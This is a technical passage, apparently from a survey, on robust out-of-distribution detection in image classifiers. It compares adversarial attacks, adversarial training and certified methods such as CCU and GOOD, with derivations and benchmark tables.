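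On MNIST, where the radius was 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that a large random displacement often moved the image into a flat region, so they started within 0.01 of the original. They also tried starting from a version with as much contrast as the ball allows, setting values above 0.7 to 1 and lowering the rest by up to 0.3. They then ran a form of PGD that halves the step whenever confidence fails to rise and lengthens it by a tenth after each success, because a fixed step can easily jump from a slope into a flat region.

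The researchers also used transfer attacks, which continued the search from the most confident images found for each of the other networks. CEDA looked much more robust without these attacks. Outlier exposure did not, although its objective is nearly the same, so it is hard to predict from the training method which attack will be needed.

For colour images, Meinke and colleagues instead reduced the contrast, starting from the point in the ball closest to uniform grey. Their other six starting points were three random images in the ball and three copies of the original with added noise of standard deviation 0.0001. They also used Square Attack, which changes random square patches and keeps the changes that raise the score. It needs no gradient, and they allowed it 5,000 queries per image. Where the score is perfectly flat, though, it too has nothing to guide it until a random change happens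 to move the image out of the flat region.

Certificates can show how close an attack is to optimal. Meinke and colleagues prove that, for their detector ProoD, no attack could have lowered any of the main adversarial AUCs by more than another 1.4 points. Their attack was therefore nearly optimal on ProoD, but this doesn't show that it was nearly optimal on ACET and ATOM, which have no certificates. Meinke and colleagues think a better attack could well lower ATOM's CIFAR-100 results.

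### The 2022 critique

Besides attacks aimed at the classifier, Azizmalayeri and colleagues objected to two other weaknesses in earlier evaluations. Many used small radii, such as 1/255 for ALOE on CIFAR-10, although changes of 8/255 are still hard to see. Others attacked only the OOD images. The researchers retrained most of the earlier defences at 8/255 and attacked the detection score directly, on the familiar images, the OOD images or both. The AUCs below are for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD sets:

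| Detector | Untouched | Familiar images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OSAD | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

OSAD and HAT don't use outliers. OSAD trains a classifier to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, and HAT is a form of adversarial training that reduces accuracy less than usual. The researchers tried several detection scores on most networks, and the table shows one score per network: softmax confidence for ALOE, recalibrated class probabilities for OSAD and HAT, and distance from the training classes for the transformer.

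OSAD's detection AUC depended heavily on the target of the attack. It was 81.3% when the researchers attacked the classifier and 54.4% when they attacked the detection score on the same in-distribution images. The last column of the table is the harshest test, because altering both images in a pair effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to alter one image at a time.

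The attacks targeted each detector's own score, but they were not thorough for networks trained to be flat. Most of the earlier defences were tested with ten steps from one random start. ATOM was tested with 100 steps, and with CIFAR-100 as the task it still had an average AUC of 72.8% when the OOD images were altered. Meinke and colleagues had used a third of the radius and reduced the AUC of the released ATOM network for that task to between 0.2% and 15.0% on four OOD sets. A larger radius cannot raise the worst-case AUC of a given network on given images. The test sets differed and the networks may have too, but the gap could also mean that the search stalled, in which case the critique overestimated ATOM's robustness.

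### Robust features

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed as a remedy, starts from a HAT network with its last layer removed. This part, f, turns an image into a list of features. A discriminator D receives the features and outputs the probability that the image is familiar, while a generator invents features to fool it. The discriminator maximises

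average over familiar x of [min of log D(f(x')) over x' in B(x, ε)] + α · average over real outliers z of [min of log(1 − D(f(z'))) over z' in B(z, ε)] + (1 − α) · average over generated features g of log(1 − D(g))

with α = 0.5 and pictures of food as the real outliers. The first two terms contain attacks. The third does not, because the generator is already trying to deceive the discriminator, and attacking its output as well made the results worse in a version that generated images.

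ATD's evaluation was more careful than those of the earlier defences. It used 100 steps of PGD and then AutoAttack, a set of four different attacks, which lowered the AUC on altered OOD images only from 86.2% to 86.1%. Attacks transferred from seven other detectors were weaker, leaving an AUC of at least 91.4%. This is reassuring, because stronger transferred attacks would suggest that ATD's gradients were misleading. The main PGD attack still had only one random start and lacked the contrast changes that Meinke and colleagues used.

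Much of ATD's robustness comes from the HAT network's features. When the researchers replaced HAT with an ordinary network, the AUC on altered OOD images fell to 14.7%. When they kept HAT but trained the discriminator without attacks, the AUC was still 72.0%. A result from Meinke and colleagues supports this. They took a CIFAR-10 classifier that other researchers had adversarially trained to classify familiar images, and attacked its confidence on house numbers at a radius of 0.01. Its AUC under attack was 84.0%, close to the best results for ACET, compared with 90.0% without the attack. But its accuracy was 87.4%, against about 95% for an ordinary network.

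This drawback is typical of adversarial training on in-distribution images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods. The adversarially trained classifiers had lower accuracy and smaller gaps between their logits, and detection of unaltered OOD images tended to be worse in this low-accuracy range. The study did not attack the detectors, so it did not measure any robustness they gained from adversarial training.

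Azizmalayeri and colleagues also say that certified methods cannot compete with adversarial training at 8/255, but they give no figures for the comparison. ATD's 86.2% is far above any guarantee at that radius, but it is only an upper bound on the worst case. Their claim does not hold for the older defences. At 8/255, the retrained ACET and ATOM networks had adversarial AUCs of 1.1% and 1.5% on house numbers, while ProoD had a guaranteed AUC of 46.9%.

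### Sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, train a detector without outliers. Their method, SaGD, trains a network to place in-distribution images of the same class close together in two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space. During training it alters these images with Jitter, an attack that pushes the classifier's output away from the correct label. Because adversarial training tends to make the loss surface rugged, SaGD also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The detection score is the distance from an image's features to those of its k-th nearest training image, and a large distance marks the image as OOD.

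Li and colleagues tested SaGD against five standard attacks, each run for ten steps at 8/255. Averaged over these attacks and the untouched images, SaGD had an AUC of 94.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.4% for ATD and 79.1% for ATOM. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87.6%, 77.4% and 80.1%, respectively. The attacks used in training improved detection more than sharpness-aware minimisation, which gives the method its name. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, adding the attacks to training that already used sharpness-aware minimisation raised the AUC from 78.7% to 94.7%. Removing sharpness-aware minimisation from the full method left the AUC at 94.7% and raised the false positive rate from 28.7% to 30.9%.

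These figures probably overstate SaGD's robustness, because the attacks do not seem to have targeted the detection score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUC was 87.3% on unaltered images and slightly higher under four of the five attacks. An attack that targeted the score and kept the most damaging image it found could not have raised the AUC. ATOM's results raise the same doubt. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 72.6% under the PGD attack of Li and colleagues. At the same radius, Azizmalayeri and colleagues targeted ATOM's score and reduced its AUC to between 6.7% and 44.7%, depending on which images they altered. The two groups used different OOD sets, but that is very unlikely to explain so large a gap.

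An attack adapted to SaGD would move the features of an OOD image towards those of a training image, updating the nearest neighbours along the way and trying several training images as targets. It could follow the gradient of SaGD's distance score. SaGD's results against classifier attacks give little indication of how well it would withstand such an attack.

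## CCU: using density models to force low confidence

ACET and its successors lower confidence at the points an attack finds but provide no guarantee for the rest of the ball. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) introduced Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), which builds the protection into the model itself. CCU provided the first certificates of low confidence around OOD inputs. It also guarantees low confidence far from the data and gives an explicit distance at which this holds.

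### Averaging with the uniform distribution

CCU combines an ordinary classifier with two density models. A density model assigns each input a number that is high where examples of some collection are common and low where they are rare. One of CCU's models, p_in(x), describes familiar images, and the other, p_out(x), describes outliers. Let λ be the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar inputs before anyone has looked at x. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is familiar is

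w(x) = p_in(x) / [p_in(x) + λ·p_out(x)]

If x is familiar, the model uses the network's softmax probability q_y(x) for class y. If x is an outlier, no class is right, so each gets 1/K. Weighting the two cases gives the final prediction:

p_y(x) = w(x)·q_y(x) + (1 − w(x))·(1/K)

Suppose a network with ten classes is 99% confident in its prediction. If p_in is 99 times as large as λ·p_out, w is 0.99 and the final confidence is 0.98. If the ratio is reversed, w is 0.01 and the final confidence is 0.109. The formula adds the same amount to every class, so the order of the classes never changes. A bad density model can therefore make CCU's confidence too low, but it can't change the predicted class.

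Both densities are Gaussian mixtures, which are sums of bell-shaped bumps:

p_in(x) = sum over k of α_k · exp(−d(x, μ_k)² / 2σ_k²)

p_out(x) = sum over l of β_l · exp(−d(x, ν_l)² / 2θ_l²)

Each mixture has 100 bumps, with centres μ_k or ν_l and widths σ_k or θ_l. The widths determine the heights α_k and β_l, because a density must integrate to 1. The distance is d(x, y) = ‖C^(−1/2)(x − y)‖, where C is the covariance matrix of the training images. Under this distance, a step of a given size counts as shorter in directions where the training images vary more. Meinke and Hein raise any eigenvalue of C below a millionth of the largest one to that value, so the same step can count at most 1,000 times as much in one direction as in another.

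CCU uses Gaussian mixtures, although they are crude models of images, because their formula is simple enough to bound by hand and the guarantees depend on that bound. Variational autoencoders, normalising flows and generative adversarial networks are much more powerful, but nobody could control the densities they assign far from their training data, and other researchers had found that they sometimes assign high likelihoods to unfamiliar images.

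Training fits all three parts together by maximum likelihood. The loss applies outlier exposure to the final prediction instead of the network's own output, and adds terms that reward high density on the training images and outliers. Meinke and Hein set λ to 1 and took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. Rashid and colleagues note that this dataset is no longer available, so anyone refitting the outlier density needs a substitute.

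### Why the outlier Gaussians must be wider

The network inside CCU is still a ReLU network, and its own confidence still tends to 1 far from the data. The guarantee therefore requires its weight w(x) to vanish there. Write r(x) for the ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). Since the network's confidence is at most 1,

confidence ≤ w + (1 − w)/K = (1/K) · (1 + K·r/λ) / (1 + r/λ) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + (K − 1)·r/λ)

so confidence tends to 1/K wherever r tends to 0.

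Take one dimension and one bump per density, both centred at 0, with σ = 1 for familiar data and θ = 2 for outliers. The familiar bump is twice as high and half as wide, and the ratio is

r(x) = 2 · exp(−x²/2 + x²/8) = 2 · exp(−3x²/8)

This ratio is 2 at the centre, 0.45 at x = 2 and 0.005 at x = 4. With ten classes and λ = 1, the upper bound on confidence at these points falls from 0.70 to 0.38 and then to 0.104. If the widths are swapped, the ratio becomes ½·exp(3x²/8), which grows without limit, and the network's overconfidence returns in full. With equal widths the squared terms cancel, but the ratio still goes to infinity on one side unless the centres coincide.

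Meinke and Hein therefore require every outlier bump to be wider than every familiar one. After each training step, they raise any θ_l below twice the largest σ_k to that value. This requirement is stricter than necessary for the limit, since one sufficiently wide outlier bump would eventually dominate all the familiar ones.

Their Theorem 3.1 turns this into a distance. Let μ be the familiar centre closest to x in units of its own width σ, and let t = d(x, μ). No familiar bump's exponential factor exceeds that of μ, so p_in(x) is at most A·exp(−t²/2σ²), where A is the sum of all the α_k. The outlier density is at least as large as any one of its terms. For a bump with centre ν, height β and width θ, the triangle inequality gives d(x, ν) ≤ t + D, where D = d(μ, ν). Hence

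r(x) ≤ (A/β) · exp(−t²/2σ² + (t + D)²/2θ²)

Because θ > σ, the negative term wins for large t. Solving the quadratic inequality shows that every class probability is at most (1 + ε)/K, for any small ε > 0, once

t ≥ D·(2/Δ + 1/√Δ) + θ·√(2·log(S)/Δ), where Δ = θ²/σ² − 1 and S = (K − 1)·A / (ε·λ·β)

Adding the distance from μ to the training image nearest x gives a sufficient distance from the training data. The published theorem omits the 2 inside the square root, and its version in the main text also omits λ, but the proof produces both.

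The missing factor of 2 changes the distance at which low confidence is guaranteed. For single bumps with a common centre in 3,072 dimensions (the size of a CIFAR image), with θ = 2σ, ten classes and λ = 1, the corrected formula keeps confidence below 0.11 from 75.4σ outward. Without the 2, that distance would be 53.3σ. A random draw from the familiar Gaussian lies about 55.4σ from its centre, so the printed formula would imply near-uniform predictions where familiar images are most common.

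In the same example, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.001 increases the required distance only from 75.4σ to 75.5σ. In high dimensions, CCU therefore behaves almost like a switch, giving the network's prediction on one side of a surface and the uniform distribution on the other.

The theorem can apply to valid images, unlike the limit for an image multiplied by an ever larger number. Neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly have similar values, so training images vary little in directions that change a pixel relative to its neighbours. Uniform noise varies greatly in those directions, so it is far from the data as measured by d, even though all its values lie between 0 and 1.

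### A certificate for a ball

The same ratio gives a certificate for every input within distance R of a chosen input x_0. By the triangle inequality, such an input can be at most R closer to a familiar centre than x_0 is, and at most R further from an outlier centre. Put the most favourable distance into every term of p_in and the least favourable into every term of p_out:

b(R) = [sum over k of α_k · exp(−max(d(x_0, μ_k) − R, 0)² / 2σ_k²)] / [sum over l of β_l · exp(−(d(x_0, ν_l) + R)² / 2θ_l²)]

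The ratio r(x) cannot exceed b(R) anywhere in the ball, so Corollary 3.1 states that

confidence in the ball ≤ (1/K) · (1 + K·b/λ) / (1 + b/λ)

With ten classes and b/λ = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 × 1.10/1.01, or about 0.109. It rises to 0.55 when b/λ = 1 and to 0.99, which is useless, when b/λ = 100. The formula does not depend on the network's weights, so the certificate holds for any architecture and requires computing only a few hundred distances. Because b(R) grows with R, one can choose an acceptable confidence and use bisection to find the largest ball that meets it.

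The bound can be very loose, because it evaluates the familiar bump at the near edge of the ball and the outlier bump at the far edge, although no single input is at both. In the one-dimensional example with x_0 = 6, the certified upper bound on confidence is 0.103 for R = 1. For R = 2, the bound uses the familiar bump at 4 and the outlier bump at 8, which gives b = 2 and a certificate of 0.70, even though the densities keep confidence below 0.105 at every point between 4 and 8.

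### Attacking ten detectors around noise

Meinke and Hein used these balls to test CCU and nine other detectors. For each of five classification tasks, they took 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each one in which CCU's confidence provably stays at or below 1.1/K, which is 11% for ten classes and 1.1% for CIFAR-100. They then ran PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts to search the valid images in each ball for the one that each detector scored as most familiar. An attack succeeded if that image scored higher than the median familiar image.

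Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times with random units switched off and treats disagreement between the runs as a sign of an outlier. The deep ensemble averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input before scoring it. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax and the loss. The GAN method trains the classifier to have low confidence on generated images near the edge of the in-distribution data. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

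| Detector | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (softmax confidence) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 72.5 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ODIN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Evidential deep learning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
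| GAN method | 43.5 | 99.0 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ACET | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these detectors handle unperturbed noise well. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUC of 98.8% against uniform noise and the ensemble had 96.6%, but both fell to 0.0% after the attack.

CCU's row of zeros was almost guaranteed, because Meinke and Hein chose balls where CCU has a certificate. The experiment shows that the other detectors fail there, but it does not rank the detectors, since balls of another shape or around other images could favour a different method. For example, the ACET network in the table was trained on attacked photographs from Tiny Images. When Meinke and Hein trained ACET on attacked uniform noise instead, the attack's success rate rose from 0% to 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.0% to 95.5% on house numbers.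 They explain that ACET's training covered l-infinity balls, which are cubes, while CCU's balls are stretched ellipsoids, and the two overlap little.

The ellipsoids are also large, and some of the images that the attacks found look quite different from the original noise. If an ellipsoid contained a picture of a digit, high confidence on that picture would be correct. Meinke and Hein checked that no ellipsoid contained any training or test image, but this doesn't rule out other images that a person would recognise.

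Even CCU's perfect score depends partly on the attack used to measure it. On CIFAR-10, the AUC is 100% under attack, but the certificates guarantee only 94.71%, because 529 of the 10,000 test images got a confidence below 11% and the certificates alone cannot place them above the noise. The guaranteed AUC is 98.70% on CIFAR-100 and 99.92% on house numbers. These guarantees are strong, but they cover only inputs that hardly anyone would mistake for a photograph.

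### Images near the task, and l-infinity balls

On ordinary OOD images, CCU performed about as well as outlier exposure. With CIFAR-10 as the task, its AUC was 98.2% against house numbers and 94.2% against CIFAR-100, compared with 98.8% and 95.3% for outlier exposure. Its error rate was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary network. The certificates do not extend to such images, however. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who include both of CCU's inventors, reported in 2020 that the certificates give nothing useful for inputs relatively close to the task, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. A chimpanzee and a dog can have similar colours and a similar coarse layout, and two density models that are each a sum of a hundred bumps distinguish poorly between such images. With ten classes and λ = 1, the bound on confidence is 0.55 where the two densities are equal, and it comes near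 the ideal 0.1 only where p_in is far below p_out.

Changing the shape of the ball causes a separate problem. To certify an l-infinity ball of radius ε, one needs an ellipsoid that contains the whole cube. A corner of the cube lies at an ordinary distance of ε·√n from the centre, where n is the number of pixel values. If it points along the ellipsoid's thinnest axis, that distance counts as

R = ε · √(n/c)

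where c is the smallest eigenvalue of C. (Bitterwolf and colleagues write the formula with the largest eigenvalue of C, but the inequality needs the largest eigenvalue of its inverse, which is 1/c.) In two dimensions, with eigenvalues of 1 and one millionth and ε = 0.01, R is 14.1. The ellipse then just covers a corner 0.014 away along its thin axis and extends 14.1 along the other, a thousand times as far. The certificate must hold over that whole region, most of which the attacker can't reach. For real images the required R was so large that, even around uniform noise, the bounds exceeded the highest confidence on any test image. CCU's guaranteed AUC was 0 for every OOD set. Bitterwolf and colleagues stress that, for noise, this reflects a mismatch between the two kinds of ball and not a failure on CCU's own terms.

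A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists, so CCU was also attacked in l-infinity balls. The AUCs below add to the result for house numbers, where an attack on the CIFAR-10 network reduced the AUC to 14.8%.

| Task and radius | OOD images | CCU, untouched | CCU, attacked | Outlier exposure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Letters | 92.9% | 3.1% | 50.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
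| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-100 | 100.0% | 52.5% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | CIFAR-100 | 93.0% | 23.3% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Classrooms | 99.3% | 38.2% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | Uniform noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 75.7% |

CCU kept a perfect AUC on noise, so the densities seem to protect it even though the certificate for the cube is empty. On images closer to the task the protection is weak or absent, and in the first four rows CCU did no better under attack than outlier exposure, which has no density models. The result for letters is much worse. One possible reason is the joint training. When the densities already give an outlier a tiny w(x), the loss is almost at its minimum whatever the network outputs, so the network barely learns to give low confidence. If an attacker can then shift a similar image to where w(x) is large, nothing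 else keeps the confidence low. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023), a dissertation that covers this line of work, reaches a similar conclusion. It lists the approach's strengths as easy training, freedom of architecture and low confidence very far from the in-distribution data. Its weakness is that the guarantees cover only very specific perturbations and only data that is very easy to distinguish from in-distribution data.

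Rashid and colleagues object to the density models themselves, because modelling how images are distributed is harder than classifying them. They did not test CCU, but they tested DDU, which fits a Gaussian mixture to the last hidden layer of an ordinary trained network. With CIFAR-10 as the task and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, DDU accepted none of the noise images scaled up by a factor of 10,000, while outlier exposure accepted all of them. On more ordinary OOD sets, DDU accepted 38.0% of images and outlier exposure 11.7%. PreLoad, their own method with a fast-growing extra logit, accepted none of the scaled noise and 6.0% of the ordinary OOD images. The comparison is not quite fair to density models, since DDU trains without outliers and the other two methods use them. Still, on MNIST DDU accepted 47.7% of ordinary OOD images, while the plain network, also trained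 without outliers, accepted only 10.9%.

CCU also trains its network on outliers, which avoids some of this weakness, but its certificates still come only from the Gaussians. Meinke and colleagues later replaced the Gaussians but kept the weighted average with the uniform distribution.

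## GOOD: bounding confidence layer by layer

GOOD, short for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, computes its certificates from the classifier's own weights, so it needs no density models like CCU's, which gave no useful bounds for l-infinity balls. Bitterwolf and colleagues include the certified bound in the training loss so that the network learns to keep it low around outliers. The bounds are also low, to varying degrees, for kinds of OOD images not used in training.

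### Passing ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces every number in a network with a range. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) made it a practical way to train classifiers with provable robustness. The paper's motivating example is a handwritten eight that a small network seemed to classify robustly. PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts found no error, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same perturbation ball that the network classified as a two.

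For the ball B(z, ε), the value of pixel i ranges from max(z_i − ε, 0) to min(z_i + ε, 1). Suppose that the inputs of some layer range from l to u. Let W⁺ be the layer's weight matrix with the negative entries set to 0, and W⁻ the same matrix with the positive entries set to 0. After the ReLU, the layer's outputs lie between

l' = relu(W⁺·l + W⁻·u + b) and u' = relu(W⁺·u + W⁻·l + b)

A positive weight contributes most when its input is largest, and a negative weight when its input is smallest, so the two need separate treatment. The ReLU never decreases, so applying it to each end of a range gives the new range. The new ranges become the inputs to the next layer, and so on up to the logits. Convolutions are linear, so the same rule covers them.

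An equivalent form tracks the centre of each range and its half-width. The centres pass through the layer like an ordinary input, and the half-widths are multiplied by |W|, the matrix of absolute weights. This takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took Gowal and colleagues 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and two minutes with an earlier certification method.

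Each step keeps every value that some image in the ball can produce, so the final ranges contain every possible output. They may also contain outputs that no image in the ball produces. An example is a network with a single input x = 0.5 with radius 0.1, two hidden units relu(x) and relu(1 − x), and two classes whose logits differ by the sum of the two units minus 1.

| Quantity | True range | IBP range |
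|---|---|---|
| x | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| relu(x) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| relu(1 − x) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Sum of the two units | exactly 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| Logit difference | exactly 0 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| Confidence | exactly 0.50 | at most 0.55 |

The second unit has a weight of −1 and an offset of 1, so its upper bound comes from the lower end of x: 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Each unit's range is exact, but relu(x) reaches 0.6 only at x = 0.6, and relu(1 − x) only at x = 0.4. IBP keeps the two ranges but not the relation between them, so it must allow for both units being at 0.6 together. The resulting error of 0.05 in the confidence is harmless, but if the output weights were 50 times as large, the logit difference would range from −10 to 10 and the certified upper bound on the confidence would be 0.99995, while the true confidence would still be 0.50.

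### How loose the ranges are

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) expresses this loss of information as a formula. For two linear layers with weights W_1 and W_2, the true output range has half-width |W_2·W_1|·ε, while IBP gives |W_2|·|W_1|·ε. In the example, the true half-width is |1·1 + 1·(−1)|·0.1 = 0 because the two terms cancel. IBP takes the absolute values first, so the terms cannot cancel, and it gives (1 + 1)·0.1 = 0.2.

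Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true width of the output range divided by the width that interval bound propagation (IBP) computes. For two linear layers with random initial weights and 500 units between them, tightness is about 0.056, so the IBP range is about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth. With six such layers, it is at most 0.056³, so the range is more than 5,000 times too wide. They measured the same trends in ReLU networks.

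IBP therefore gives no useful upper bound on the confidence of networks trained without it. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed the bound for an ordinary classifier and for networks trained with outlier exposure or ACET, and the average bound was 100.0% on every OOD set they tried.

Training can make the IBP bound tighter, because the weights can adapt to it. Gowal and colleagues trained classifiers to minimise an IBP bound on the classification loss, then checked them with both IBP and a much slower, nearly exact solver. On MNIST with a radius of 0.3, IBP failed to prove 8.21% of the test images safe, and the solver failed on 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 2/255, at 55.88% against 49.98%. More precise bounds are slower to compute, and Mao and colleagues report that training with them usually gives worse results, apparently because they are harder to optimise.

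### From logit differences to confidence

To bound the confidence, GOOD needs an upper bound D_kl on f_k − f_l over the whole ball for every pair of classes k and l. It subtracts the rows of the last weight matrix before applying the IBP rule, as Gowal and colleagues had done for classification, because this gives a tighter bound than subtracting the separate ranges of the two logits. For example, suppose that f_k = 3h and f_l = 2h, where the hidden unit h lies between 0 and 1. The separate ranges allow a difference of 3, but subtracting the weights first gives f_k − f_l = h, which is at most 1.

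The probability of class k can be written as 1 / [sum over l of exp(−(f_k − f_l))]. Putting the upper bound D_kl in place of each difference makes every exponential as small as it can be, and the fraction as large as it can be:

confidence in the ball ≤ max over k of 1 / [sum over l of exp(−D_kl)]

where D_kk = 0. With ten classes, the certificate is 0.10 if all the D_kl are 0. If all of them except D_kk are 0.5, it is 0.15, and it rises to 0.45 for 2 and to 0.94 for 5. A useful certificate thus requires the network to hold all its logits within a narrow band over the entire ball. The formula adds a little looseness of its own, since the differences for one class may reach their maxima at different images.

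Bitterwolf and colleagues use this bound to evaluate networks, but minimising it caused numerical problems, so for training they keep only M, the largest of all the D_kl. No term in the sum is smaller than exp(−M), so the confidence is at most exp(M)/K. For M = 2 and ten classes this gives 0.74, while the full formula might give 0.45. Both bounds reach the ideal 1/K when M = 0.

Early in training, M can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. The loss for an outlier z therefore grows only logarithmically:

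L(z; ε) = log(M²/2 + 1)

An M of 1,000 costs 13.1 instead of 1,000. When M is small, the loss is close to M²/2, so training still distinguishes between a good bound and a slightly better one. The full objective is

average of −log p_y(x) over labelled training data + κ · average of L(z; ε) over training outliers

with κ = 0.3 for MNIST and κ = 1 for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

### Exempting the hardest outliers

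This objective assumes that the outliers differ clearly from the task's own images. Bitterwolf and colleagues drew their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and removed the CIFAR pictures, but other photographs of cats, ships and trucks remained. A network can't give those photographs a low certified confidence and still be confident about the cats, ships and trucks it is trained to classify.

Quantile GOOD exempts these cases from the worst-case loss. It sorts the outliers in each batch by L(z; ε) and applies that loss only to those with the lowest values. The rest get L(z; 0), which penalizes high confidence on the image itself but not elsewhere in the ball around it. GOOD80, for example, applies the worst-case loss to 80% of the outliers, or 102 in a batch of 128, and the ordinary loss to the other 26. ATOM sorts its outliers for the opposite purpose, to concentrate on those that are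 hardest for the network.

The sorting mostly works as intended. With CIFAR-10 as the task, the exempted images included objects from the CIFAR classes. They tended to be dark with MNIST and to show few objects with SVHN, so in both cases they looked somewhat like the in-distribution data.

### House numbers and digits

The networks were plain stacks of convolutional and fully connected layers, trained with 50 million outliers, so that a typical outlier appeared only once. GOOD100, which certifies every outlier, gave the best overall results on SVHN and MNIST:

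| Task and radius | OOD images | AUC, untouched | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | Classrooms | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| SVHN, 0.03 | Smooth noise | 96.7% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10 in grey | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |

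On SVHN, the guaranteed AUC was at least 97.3% for all four main OOD sets, which included CIFAR-100 and uniform noise. The network's accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary network of the same design. At twice the radius used in training, the guaranteed AUC against CIFAR-10 was still 82.9%.

SVHN is a favourable case because house numbers look like one another and little like other photographs. Smooth noise is harder, and Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that its soft gradients resemble those in pictures of house numbers. Outlier exposure does far worse on smooth noise, with an adversarial AUC of 8.0%.

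The MNIST network detected letters very well, but this performance was far from certified. Although it was not trained on letters, it separated unperturbed letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%. Its average confidence was 98.4% on digits and 27.1% on letters, compared with 87.9% on letters for outlier exposure and 75.0% for ACET. A perfect AUC is impossible because some handwritten letters, such as l, are identical to digits. However, the network's confidence did not always match human judgments of similarity. It usually rejected the letter o, which people easily mistake for a zero, and was surprisingly confident on y.

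Under attack the AUC fell to 53.8%, and the certificates guarantee an AUC of only 3.3%. The average certified upper bound on confidence for a letter was 99.2%, barely below the trivial bound of 100%. Letters consist of pen strokes like those the network must recognise with confidence in digits. The radius of 0.3 is also thirty times the one used for CIFAR-10, so IBP has to cover a very large set of images around each letter.

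### The trade-off on CIFAR-10

With CIFAR-10 as the task and a radius of 0.01, certifying every outlier damages ordinary detection. The AUCs below are for CIFAR-100 images, the hardest of the four main OOD sets:

| Network | Accuracy | AUC, untouched | Adversarial AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
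| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD20 | 88.5% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
| GOOD60 | 90.2% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD90 | 90.2% | 81.7% | 51.5% | 49.6% |
| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

As the certified share of outliers grows, the guarantee improves but detection of untouched images gets worse. GOOD100 is worse at detecting untouched CIFAR-100 images than an ordinary classifier trained without outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD80 the best compromise. GOOD80's confidence provably stays below 22.7% throughout the ball around the chimpanzee photograph that fooled outlier exposure after an invisible change.

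That photograph is one of the easier cases. GOOD80's average confidence was 64.1% on CIFAR-10 images and 23.1% on unmodified CIFAR-100 images, but the average certificate for CIFAR-100 images was 64.4%. Because the certificates are about as high as the confidence on CIFAR-10 images, only 42.3% of the pairs are provably safe. The attacks broke 51.8%, which leaves about 6% undecided.

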